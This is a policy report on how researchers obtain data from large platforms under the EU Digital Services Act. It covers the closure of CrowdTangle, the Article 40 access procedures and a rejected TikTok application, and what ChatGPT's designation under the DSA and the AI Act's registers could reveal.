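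The test probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Some users will have deleted posts in the months between recording and searching, and much of the missing data may be of no use to researchers. Bekavac and Mayer also had trouble matching posts, because the Library gives each one a new identifier and cannot find a post from its web address. They used one Instagram account, and Meta has changed its definition of public data several times since. CrowdTangle was biased towards large accounts, so it might have done no better. But a researcher who relies on the Library to describe what voters saw could be missing a large part of it without knowing which part.

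A Canadian project described in *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) had collected Facebook posts by politicians and news outlets since early 2022. Its Facebook data stopped on the day CrowdTangle closed, because the clean room did not fit the project's system and the team could not build an alternative in time. For Instagram, the team switched to scraping, which it considers more fragile. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. It took most of its data from Sotrender, a commercial analytics service, and used the Library to fill in days on which Sotrender wrongly showed no posts. Long studies of Facebook are therefore still possible, and the Library can help with them, but this one depended on a commercial supplier with its own access to Facebook's data.

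Meta told researchers in a presentation that it protects privacy by removing some personal identifiers, encrypting others and deleting researchers' files after 30 days. It said it doesn't limit research topics or review publications. The privacy protections matter because the Library includes people with a few hundred followers, who may not expect strangers to copy their posts in bulk. Deleting files also limits how long researchers can keep posts that their authors have taken down. The case for these protections is much weaker for politicians, broadcasters and large pages, which were most of what CrowdTangle covered. Meta conceded this when it allowed downloads from well-known accounts, so it could have kept a more open tool for those accounts and put the rest behind the clean room.

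### The Commission's case

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. One of its concerns was that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle without an "adequate replacement" shortly before the European Parliament elections in June, which could harm public debate and the elections. Meta responded by adding a CrowdTangle dashboard for each EU country, but still closed the whole tool in August as planned.

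In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached their obligations to give researchers access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* that the Commission thought the companies' procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the rules.

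Neither issue is settled. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but the commitments described in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* cover only how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation. Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026) reports that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved. The Commission is also still investigating the lack of an election-monitoring tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). CrowdTangle has been closed for more than two years, so even a decision against Meta would come too late for the elections held since then.

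### The risks of a voluntary tool

CrowdTangle's users had access only because Meta chose to give it. Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers a right to public data, but it does not oblige a company to keep any particular tool running, and commercial newsrooms still depend on the company's goodwill. That goodwill is least reliable when a tool is working well, because the findings that show the tool's value to the public often embarrass the company that owns it.

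Meta set the five-month notice period itself. The Canadian team's experience shows that five months can be too short to rebuild a data system, let alone to apply for access and learn to work in a clean room. An enforceable notice period would have helped, particularly one that required Meta to run the old and new tools side by side long enough for researchers to compare their results.

Users also had no guarantee that they could still consult the old record. Scholars have cited CrowdTangle data in thousands of articles, and nobody can now repeat the original searches. Someone who saved a table of posts cannot easily find the same posts in the Library. Meta could have reduced this loss by giving an outside archive a copy of the record, or at least a key that matched old identifiers to new ones.

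The closure did so much damage partly because so many projects relied on one source. Illuminating, which analysed US presidential candidates' social media accounts during the campaign, used CrowdTangle for Facebook, and Hamilton 68, which tracked Russian influence campaigns, also depended on it. Some newsrooms are now trying to rely less on any single source. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) describes Arbiter, which uses AI agents to collect and analyse posts from Facebook, Instagram and at least six other networks. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the Philippine news site Rappler have adopted it. Arbiter draws on platforms' APIs, academic collections and scraping companies, so it could keep working if it lost any one of them, but its users still have no right to the data.

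## How does vetted researcher access work in the EU, and has it delivered data?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, which CrowdTangle's users never had. Paragraph 12 lets them ask a company directly for data already visible on its service, such as public posts. Paragraph 4 lets them apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which can require the company to give them non-public data. Paragraph 12 has produced some data and several enforcement cases. Paragraph 4, which researchers have been able to use since late October 2025, had produced no data by mid-September 2026.

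### Asking a company for public data

Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny*, obliges companies to provide public data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Applicants do not have to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and ask for no more than they need. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU.

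The company decides who meets these conditions, so it chooses which of the people who want to investigate it get the data. A coordinator cannot request public data on a researcher's behalf, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide for applicants by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. A rejected researcher can complain to a coordinator or the European Commission. But the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that the Commission gives no opinion on individual cases and acts only if it suspects a systemic breach. A complaint may therefore help later applicants more than the researcher who made it.

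*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers soon ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. Some of its authors lead the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project that has followed researchers' applications since early 2024.

Besides its cases against X, Meta and TikTok, the Commission opened a case against AliExpress that also concerned public data. It accepted binding commitments from the company in June 2025.

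Some researchers have tried to use paragraph 12 to create an ongoing record. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the Collaboratory asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU member states. With such lists, each research team would not have to apply separately, but researchers would need some way to check them because they would be based on the companies' own viewing figures.

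### How to get non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. It came into force on 29 October 2025.

Each company must publish a data catalogue that describes the data it holds, how it organises that data, and how it thinks researchers should access it. The catalogue should cover the risks the company has identified in its own yearly assessments. It need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it leaves out. The delegated act lists examples of data they might request, such as what individual users saw, how a platform personalises recommendations, the results of experiments on new features, and the log of changes to a moderation system.

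Researchers apply through an online portal. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on each application. Researchers can apply to that coordinator directly or to the one in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. Applicants may live outside the EU as long as they study risks inside it. Researchers studying more than one platform must submit a separate application for each.

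Each application must meet seven conditions.

| What applicants must show | What the coordinator looks for |
|---|---|
| They belong to a research organisation | An employment contract or other proof of affiliation |
| They are independent of commercial interests | A declaration covering the project |
| Who funds the research | The funder, the amount, and the nature and length of the support |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | The risks they foresee and their safeguards, with a legal basis for using any personal data |
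| They need this data, for this period | How they chose the data, and why any other source of it will not do |
| The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, or a company's measures against them | A description of the planned work |
| They will publish the results free of charge | A commitment to do so |

The Irish guide says that a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Journalists who are not affiliated with a research organisation cannot use paragraph 4. Applicants also have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, and the guide warns that disclosing those interests is not enough.

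The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on the application. It can take longer if it explains why and sets a new date. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which states when access begins and ends and on what terms. It also publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what data requests have been approved.

The terms of access depend on how sensitive the data is. The company may have to send the data to the researchers, or the researchers may have to work in a secure computing environment run by the company or a third party. The operator of that environment must log who uses it, restrict each researcher to the approved data, and provide enough computing power for the project. The company may not impose its own deletion rules or ban standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the reasoned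 request allows it. Users of the Meta Content Library had complained about both kinds of restriction, so the rule is an improvement on paper.

A company that objects has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing it would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

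If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The coordinator can decline, but if it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last 40 more. If they don't reach an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands. The company can also go to court at any stage. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives, because the time limits are tight.

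The company must tell the coordinator within three working days of providing the data. It must also give the researchers whatever they need to understand the data, such as a codebook explaining each field. The coordinator can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

If everyone used all the time allowed, these stages would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, without counting extensions or court cases. That may be tolerable for studying a past election, but it is too slow for monitoring a current one.

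### The rejected TikTok application

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes how their application failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities studies how people make money from political content. They were interested in the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. They argued that this could be a systemic risk to elections. Their argument was supported by the Commission's own investigation of TikTok over election risks, opened in December 2024.

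Some of the data they asked for, such as posts with particular hashtags or from particular accounts, was public in principle but hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's API. The rest was non-public and included data on reshares outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team wanted to measure the risks from paid political content, see how openly people disclosed the payments, and find out how TikTok applied its rules in practice.

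They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, the Irish regulator refused, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. It found that the application failed five of the seven conditions:

- The researchers had not proved their affiliation. They both worked full-time at universities, but their documents were in the wrong language.
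- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not sufficiently shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not adequately justified the data and the periods they asked for.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The two remaining conditions are funding disclosure and the purpose of the research. So the regulator apparently accepted paid political content as a suitable subject and objected to the evidence and safeguards.

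Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for relying on the data-management standards that had won them research grants, where the readers are mainly other academics. An application under Article 40 starts a legal procedure, and the result can be challenged in court. They now see it as an application by the university, whose lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to help from the start. If several universities take part, they also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak.

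The applicants had also expected Dutch administrative law to govern their case because they had applied in the Netherlands. But the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion, and the case fell under Irish law. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the revised text of the relevant Irish statute, treats an application forwarded from another country as one made in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish.

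The applicants also think they applied too soon, before much of the official guidance existed. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported new guidance from the Irish regulator on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

Goanta and Iamnitchi probably criticize themselves too harshly. Two members of the team had taken part in European Research Council pilot discussions on how to put Article 40 into practice, so they would have known more than most other applicants. Asking them for a translated proof of employment would not have weakened any safeguard. The regulator's caution about security is easier to defend, because the request covered posts that users had reported, and a leak could harm people who had no say in the study.

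A successful application might still produce findings that nobody else can check. The Irish guide says researchers may not show the data to reviewers, share it with anyone outside the approved team or use it for a second project. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that these restrictions fit badly with peer review, and suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of review and publication. Another team that doubted a result would have to apply for the same data itself. By contrast, the Commission's engineers could repeat the kinds of searches that outsiders had run in X's ad library.

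### Applications and approvals so far

By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start, though no researcher had yet obtained it.

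Four months later, coordinators had still not approved any applications, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on her conference talk of 16 September, in which she said that coordinators put applicants through several rounds of questions before even considering approval. No approval seems to have been announced since.

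Weller's talk took place more than 80 working days after 19 May, so all 49 applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay by then. The Commission has not said how many applicants the coordinators refused, how many withdrew, and how many are still waiting. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the problem is weak applications or slow regulators.

#### The request about Google's AI Overviews

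One of the first applications concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that these summaries could deprive news sites of the visitors they depend on. The group also found several Overviews in September 2025 that still named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor of Germany, although Google had said that it would not show Overviews for news or politics.

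AlgorithmWatch could find those errors by typing in searches, but only Google has the figures it requested on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say how much traffic the summaries take away from websites.

AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator for the data in the first week of the new rules. If Weller is right that no coordinator had approved an application by mid-September 2026, the group had received no data by then, and any earlier description of it as already using its access is mistaken.

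This was the group's second attempt. On 17 February 2024, when it expected the right to take effect, it had filed a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. The delegated act arrived 20 months later, long after those elections.

AlgorithmWatch also noticed that Overviews on political subjects had become rarer in its later tests. It had recently joined other organisations in a complaint to the German coordinator, but it could not tell whether Google had changed the product because of the complaint or for another reason. Test results and change logs, which the delegated act lists as examples of data researchers can request, might have settled the question.

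### The load on Ireland's regulator

Most of the designated companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, must decide most applications. It expects so many that it encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply through their own national coordinators. Those coordinators can catch missing documents early, but Coimisiún na Meán still has to examine each application in full and decide it.

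Several rules add to the regulator's workload. A team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one. The guide also requires a new application if a researcher joins an approved project or a team needs the data for longer than planned. Matheson notes that each case can involve several researchers and institutions, the company, an outside expert and a mediator. The regulator must apply copyright and data protection law as well as the DSA, and continue monitoring after it grants access.

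Interest in the scheme seemed high before it opened. Between April and June 2025, 116 researchers answered Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) about the applications they planned and the obstacles they expected. The survey does not show how many eventually applied, but 49 applications in almost seven months is a modest number for all the EU's coordinators combined. The difficulty of each case and the novelty of the procedure for everyone involved seem more likely than the volume of applications to explain why nobody has succeeded.

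Seiling and colleagues warned about the Irish bottleneck before the scheme opened. They want governments to fund coordinators properly and protect their independence, and they want research budgets to cover the considerable cost of applying and handling the data safely. Goanta and Iamnitchi ask researchers to wait until they are ready to apply, since a poor application takes up a place in the queue. That is sensible for each team, but some teams have to apply early because regulators learn what their rules mean by deciding cases.

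### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Platforms fought the rules on researchers' access. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, the platforms said that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. They wanted researchers to be accountable for any mishandling. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

That answer is partly right, since the companies do not always consider their data too sensitive to share. But the data they sell to customers may reveal much less than a person's full viewing history, which researchers can request under Article 40. The companies' fears also have a precedent. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and a political consultancy obtained it.

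The delegated act protects privacy mainly by controlling how researchers work. They must identify the risks to the people whose data they use and describe how they will reduce them, and the coordinator can require them to work in a secure environment from which they cannot remove the data. A company cannot refuse simply by claiming that data protection law forbids it to share personal data, because under the act, Article 40 creates a legal obligation that permits the sharing.

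The delegated act says that commercial considerations, such as trade secrets, should not lead to automatic refusal but may justify stricter conditions. A coordinator that receives an objection must assess how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the conditions already set would prevent it. This seems the right approach for a platform's recommendation system, for example, because researchers can often study its effects on users without publishing how it works. But nobody knows how coordinators will apply these tests, because they had sent companies no reasoned requests by mid-September.

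### What counts as data

The DSA gives researchers a right to "data" but never defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies can exploit this omission. A "floating signifier", a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a word whose meaning rival groups try to fix to suit themselves. Annabell analysed the legal texts, the catalogues that companies began to publish in November 2025, and ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft delegated act. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then designated.

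In those submissions, Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to giving any access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by building tools to log more than they already do. Annabell concludes that companies tend to reduce data to anonymous totals and ready-made datasets, which suits computer scientists better than researchers who study documents or practices.

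The definition of data matters for the TikTok application, which requested the internal guidelines that determine which posts TikTok removes. Under the definition that Booking.com and Amazon proposed, guidelines would not be data, so researchers could count removals but not learn which rules moderators followed. The delegated act supports a broader reading, since its examples include data on moderation processes. But those examples are in the preamble, which guides interpretation of the law and does not itself create duties.

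The catalogues differ almost as much as the submissions. Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables of mostly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offers the widest range, including experiments on its service and documents about moderation. Shein describes its data so vaguely that researchers may be able to ask for more than the company intended. Weller called the catalogues superficial, and GESIS plans to launch a monitor to track them.

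A sparse catalogue makes it harder to write a good application. Researchers must say exactly what data they want and why they need it, but Seiling and colleagues observe that they do not know what a platform collects. They can request data that the catalogue omits, but they may wait months to learn that it does not exist.

Meta's objection to creating new data is the most reasonable of the companies' arguments, because building a logging system can be expensive and would mean recording more about users. Article 40 partly allows for this, since a company can seek changes to a request for data it does not have. The coordinator can ask the company to justify its claim that it lacks the data. But if a platform never recorded how a feature affected its users, a vetted researcher cannot obtain that information later.

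## What will the EU's platform rules reveal about ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to be placed under the DSA's strictest duties (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for these duties. The Commission's list of designated services includes only two other search engines, Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million. OpenAI has four months to comply, so the added duties apply from January 2027.

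OpenAI does not seem to have challenged the decision. A spokesperson said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that the company was preparing to comply, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. When the Commission updated its list on 6 November, it recorded no further action on ChatGPT and had still not published the text of the decision. It also does not appear to have issued guidance on how the duties apply to a chatbot, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on a press release.

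### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT plainly fits this definition when it searches the web and writes an answer with links. It also cites the preamble of the EU's later AI Act, which says that a chatbot can serve as a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

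Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which are supposed to stay neutral towards other people's material, whereas ChatGPT writes most of its output itself. He accepts that the words "any format" help the Commission, but notes that legislators settled these categories in 2022, before chatbots had become an important source of information. This objection matters most for deciding who is liable for a false answer. It is a poor reason for less transparency, since a company that writes the answers has more influence over what people read than one that lists links. No court had interpreted the definition for generative AI by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and a ruling may not come soon if OpenAI accepts the label.

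### Search alone, or all of ChatGPT?

The figure of 159.1 million covers only ChatGPT's search features. So does the newer figure in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. But the European Commission designated "ChatGPT", which its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls a "hybrid service". MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two.

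If the designation covers only search, OpenAI does not have to assess the risks of conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, and researchers have no right to data about them. ChatGPT will probably search for someone who asks about tomorrow's train strike, but not for someone who wants to talk about a failing marriage.

The case for including chat rests on Article 34, which requires a company to assess the risks of its service and of "related systems". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could be such a system. The product's design supports this reading. ChatGPT determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of prompts, so a single conversation can move in and out of search several times. The user's earlier messages also affect the answers it writes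 after searching. In its press release, the Commission claims powers to investigate "any related system" and lists mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it does not use the web, because its model was trained on much of the internet and answers the same kinds of questions. This is less convincing, because a model cannot find a page published yesterday without searching the web. The DSA's definition of a search engine's users also refers to "indexed" information, which a model does not store in the ordinary sense.

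One argument against including chat is that the user count measured only search. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also lists ChatGPT Search and ChatGPT as separate services. The Commission has designated parts of products before. Its WhatsApp designation covered Channels but not private messages, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

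Those precedents fit ChatGPT badly, because WhatsApp users choose whether to post in a channel or send a private message, while ChatGPT often switches between chatting and searching automatically. Assessing how ChatGPT answers questions about an election would be hard without examining the model, its memory of the user and the rest of the conversation. The related-system argument therefore seems strong for any conversation that includes a search, but it is much weaker for those that don't.

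### Risk assessments, audits and reports

OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Slaughter and May (2026) note that AI services change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. OpenAI will have to decide which updates are important enough to need a new assessment. Bassini expects that the Commission could also require safeguards inside the product, such as an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger.

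Independent auditors must check OpenAI's compliance each year, but OpenAI will choose them, as X chose the auditors who passed its ad library. OpenAI must also publish figures on content moderation twice a year. Its report for 2025 shows how poorly the standard categories can fit a chatbot. OpenAI counted warnings to users under the heading for suspending a service, so anyone who took the heading literally would overestimate how many users it had suspended. It also counted each action separately, even when several concerned the same piece of content.

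Another duty is to offer a version of any recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. For ChatGPT, this might mean choosing sources without using information about the person asking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, thinks letting users switch off memory and open a temporary chat might be enough. But within one conversation a user may mention a job, an illness and a political opinion, and ChatGPT will use all of them. The DSA was drafted with feeds and ranked lists in mind, and in those it is easier to separate a query from a profile.

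### What an ad library for ChatGPT would show

OpenAI began showing ads in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. Users of the free version and the cheap Go subscription see them as labelled cards below ChatGPT's answers. According to TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, any business in Europe has been able to buy the ads directly since 31 August. The DSA applies in only 27 countries, so OpenAI can omit ads shown in at least four of those markets from its library.

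Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", short phrases describing conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* gives the example "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K". OpenAI's system uses these hints along with the current conversation, the ad and the page it links to, then runs an auction among the ads that qualify. Ads based on a user's past chats are not yet available in the EU.

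The table below shows what a library entry might contain. The bank, the ad and the figures are invented.

| Information | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| The ad | "One loan, one monthly payment. Combine your debts and get a decision in 24 hours." Logo, image and link |
| Product and subject | Debt consolidation loan; consumer credit |
| Advertiser | Example Bank AG |
| Payer, if different | Example Media, an advertising agency |
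| Dates | 11 January to 26 February 2027 |
| Groups targeted or excluded, and the main criteria | People in Germany and Austria; no exclusions |
| People reached | 412,000 (Germany 371,000; Austria 41,000) |
| Context hints, if OpenAI must disclose them | "Behind on the rent"; "worried about debt collectors"; "refused a loan by my bank" |

Without the last row, this would look like an ordinary loan offer to anyone in two countries. The hints show that the bank asked to appear beside conversations with people in financial trouble. If the library let users search the hints, a journalist could look for other lenders that had done the same.

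OpenAI has two likely reasons to withhold advertisers' hints. First, Article 39 requires platforms to disclose the criteria for ads aimed at "particular groups of recipients", and Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that hints describe conversations, not people. OpenAI's guide for advertisers already says that hints are not "targeting rules". Second, if the hints were public, rivals could copy the phrases that a successful advertiser had worked out.

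The distinction between conversations and people is hard to maintain. The same guide tells advertisers to describe "who it helps", and the running-shoe example describes a group of people, beginners preparing for a race. The advertising industry's guidance also seems to count an ad's context as a targeting criterion. IAB Europe, a trade body, lists contextual advertising without personalisation among the criteria to disclose under the DSA, according to PPC Land (2026).

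Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to settle the matter by issuing the Article 39 guidelines that X had complained were missing. That would be much quicker than waiting for a case. The Commission took two years from designating the shopping site Temu to fining it over its risk assessment.

Even with the hints, the library would show where an advertiser wanted an ad to appear, not where it actually appeared. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* promises to keep ads away from sensitive subjects, such as health and politics, and says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Nobody could check either claim from the library alone, because the first would require data on the conversations in which ads appeared and the second would require comparing answers given with and without ads.

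The promise about sensitive subjects matters more because one legal safeguard may not cover ChatGPT. The DSA bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as a person's health or political opinions, but TNW points out that the ban applies to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing rules can prevent ads targeted using sensitive information that people share with AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). The EU's general data protection law still applies.

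An ad library may not be able to capture a newer kind of ad. OpenAI already describes how users can send messages to an advertiser through an ad, and TNW reports that the company is working towards conversational ads. A library can hold one copy of a card that 412,000 people saw. But if each person then has a different exchange with the advertiser, the library would have no record of the private sales pitch that follows the card.

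### What is public about a service made of private chats?

Researchers can request public data under Article 40(12). On X, that data is mainly posts, but ChatGPT's users mostly write in private.

Some parts of ChatGPT are publicly accessible. Users can build customised versions, called GPTs, and publish them in a catalogue, where OpenAI ranks the most popular. OpenAI also runs a public forum for developers. Users can also share a conversation through a link that anyone can open, although Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no public directory of these links. Someone who sends such a link to a colleague may not expect a researcher to collect it.

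The catalogue, the forum and the shared links are also the parts of the service least like a search engine. If the designation covers only search, researchers may have no right to data from any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is also an online platform because its catalogue distributes users' creations to the public, but the Commission did not designate it as one.

ChatGPT's answers are the only remaining data that might count as "publicly accessible". Anyone can ask it a question, so researchers could argue that its answers are as public as Google results. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) supports a broad reading of the term because Article 40 already limits researchers to data that is necessary and proportionate for their work. If regulators agreed, researchers would have a strong claim to send ChatGPT thousands of questions automatically and record which websites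 it cites in each country.

That would be valuable, but it would still test the system rather than record how people use it. ChatGPT generates each answer anew, based partly on the conversation so far, so a researcher with a new account may get different answers from someone who has used the service for a year. Researchers will probably learn far less about ChatGPT through paragraph 12 than they have about social networks.

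### Which studies could get non-public data?

Vetted researchers can request more data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), though no coordinator had approved an application by mid-September 2026. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide requests for OpenAI's data. According to its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), systemic risks can come from how people use a service as well as from its design or functioning. At least three kinds of study would therefore plausibly qualify.

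One would examine whether ChatGPT takes readers away from news sites. The DSA requires companies to consider media pluralism, and AlgorithmWatch has already asked Google for similar data. Outside figures are inconclusive. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate from the analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT sent users to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million the year before. *Searching for Answers* cites research by another company, TollBit, which found that people click on links in chatbots 95.7% less often than in traditional search. Both could be true if people were asking ChatGPT far more questions about the news, but only OpenAI knows how many they asked. Monthly totals of questions, citations and clicks for each country would answer the question without exposing anyone's chats.

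Researchers could study how many people in one country, in the month before an election, asked ChatGPT how to vote, and how often it gave them a wrong date or place. They would need counts of these questions, a protected sample of answers and a log of changes to ChatGPT's safeguards. The study should qualify even if the designation covers only search, because ChatGPT would often look up voting information on the web.

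The third study would examine how ChatGPT handles users who show signs of a mental health crisis. Researchers might ask how often OpenAI's systems detected such conversations, how ChatGPT responded, and whether the responses improved after an update. The DSA lists serious harm to mental well-being among its risks, and the study would also assess OpenAI's measures against it. But many of these conversations involve no search, so OpenAI could refuse to provide the data if the designation doesn't cover the chat function.

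A request for data to study whether ChatGPT makes accountants more productive would probably fail, because productivity at work is not among the DSA's systemic risks, even though the answer could matter a great deal to employers and governments. An economist could try to present the project as research on fundamental rights, but the coordinator would then expect the data and methods to match that purpose.

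### What remains outside

Many companies build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which is not among the services listed in OpenAI's DSA report. A bank's help desk or a companionship app may therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT without giving outsiders any of the same rights, unless the app becomes a very large platform or search engine.

Actions that AI agents take on other companies' websites also seem to fall outside the designation. If ChatGPT buys a train ticket, its search for a timetable may be covered, but the purchase happens on a site that OpenAI does not run. A broad reading of "related system" might bring the agent into OpenAI's risk assessment, though it would not require OpenAI or the rail company to keep a public record of the purchase.

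A chatbot is not covered just because it resembles ChatGPT. The Commission's list does not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's separate Gemini app, and a Commission spokesperson said that it would judge language models "case-by-case", according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*. However, AI features inside a designated service can be covered by that service's designation. Google's AI Overviews come under the designation of Google Search, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

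A company's duties can therefore depend as much on where it deploys a model as on what the model does. For now, the DSA gives outsiders no comparable data on ChatGPT's stand-alone rivals, so even with a complete set of figures from OpenAI, they could not tell whether ChatGPT causes more harm than those rivals.

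## What do public registers of AI systems record?

The DSA's strictest duties depend on how many people use a service. Duties under the EU's AI Act, a separate law, depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The Act requires companies to list systems with certain sensitive uses in a central database. A tool that ranks job applicants must be listed even if only fifty employers use it. ChatGPT probably doesn't have to be listed as long as OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

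Several governments publish lists of the AI tools that their departments use, and academics have compiled a register of AI agents. Each entry describes a system as a whole and leaves out nearly everything the system did.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act treats many systems as "high-risk" if they serve one of the purposes on a list called Annex III, which covers areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. The European Commission's *Article 49*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out who must register before a system goes on sale or into use:

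- Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, must register their high-risk systems.
- Providers must also register a system that has a purpose on the list but that they have judged not to be high-risk.
- Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system.

Private companies that use a high-risk system don't have to register, though the law's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, allows them to do so voluntarily. The database could therefore show that a company sells a tool in Germany and France for ranking job applicants, but not which employers use it. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when such a tool helps make decisions about them, but nobody could use the database to find employers that fail to.

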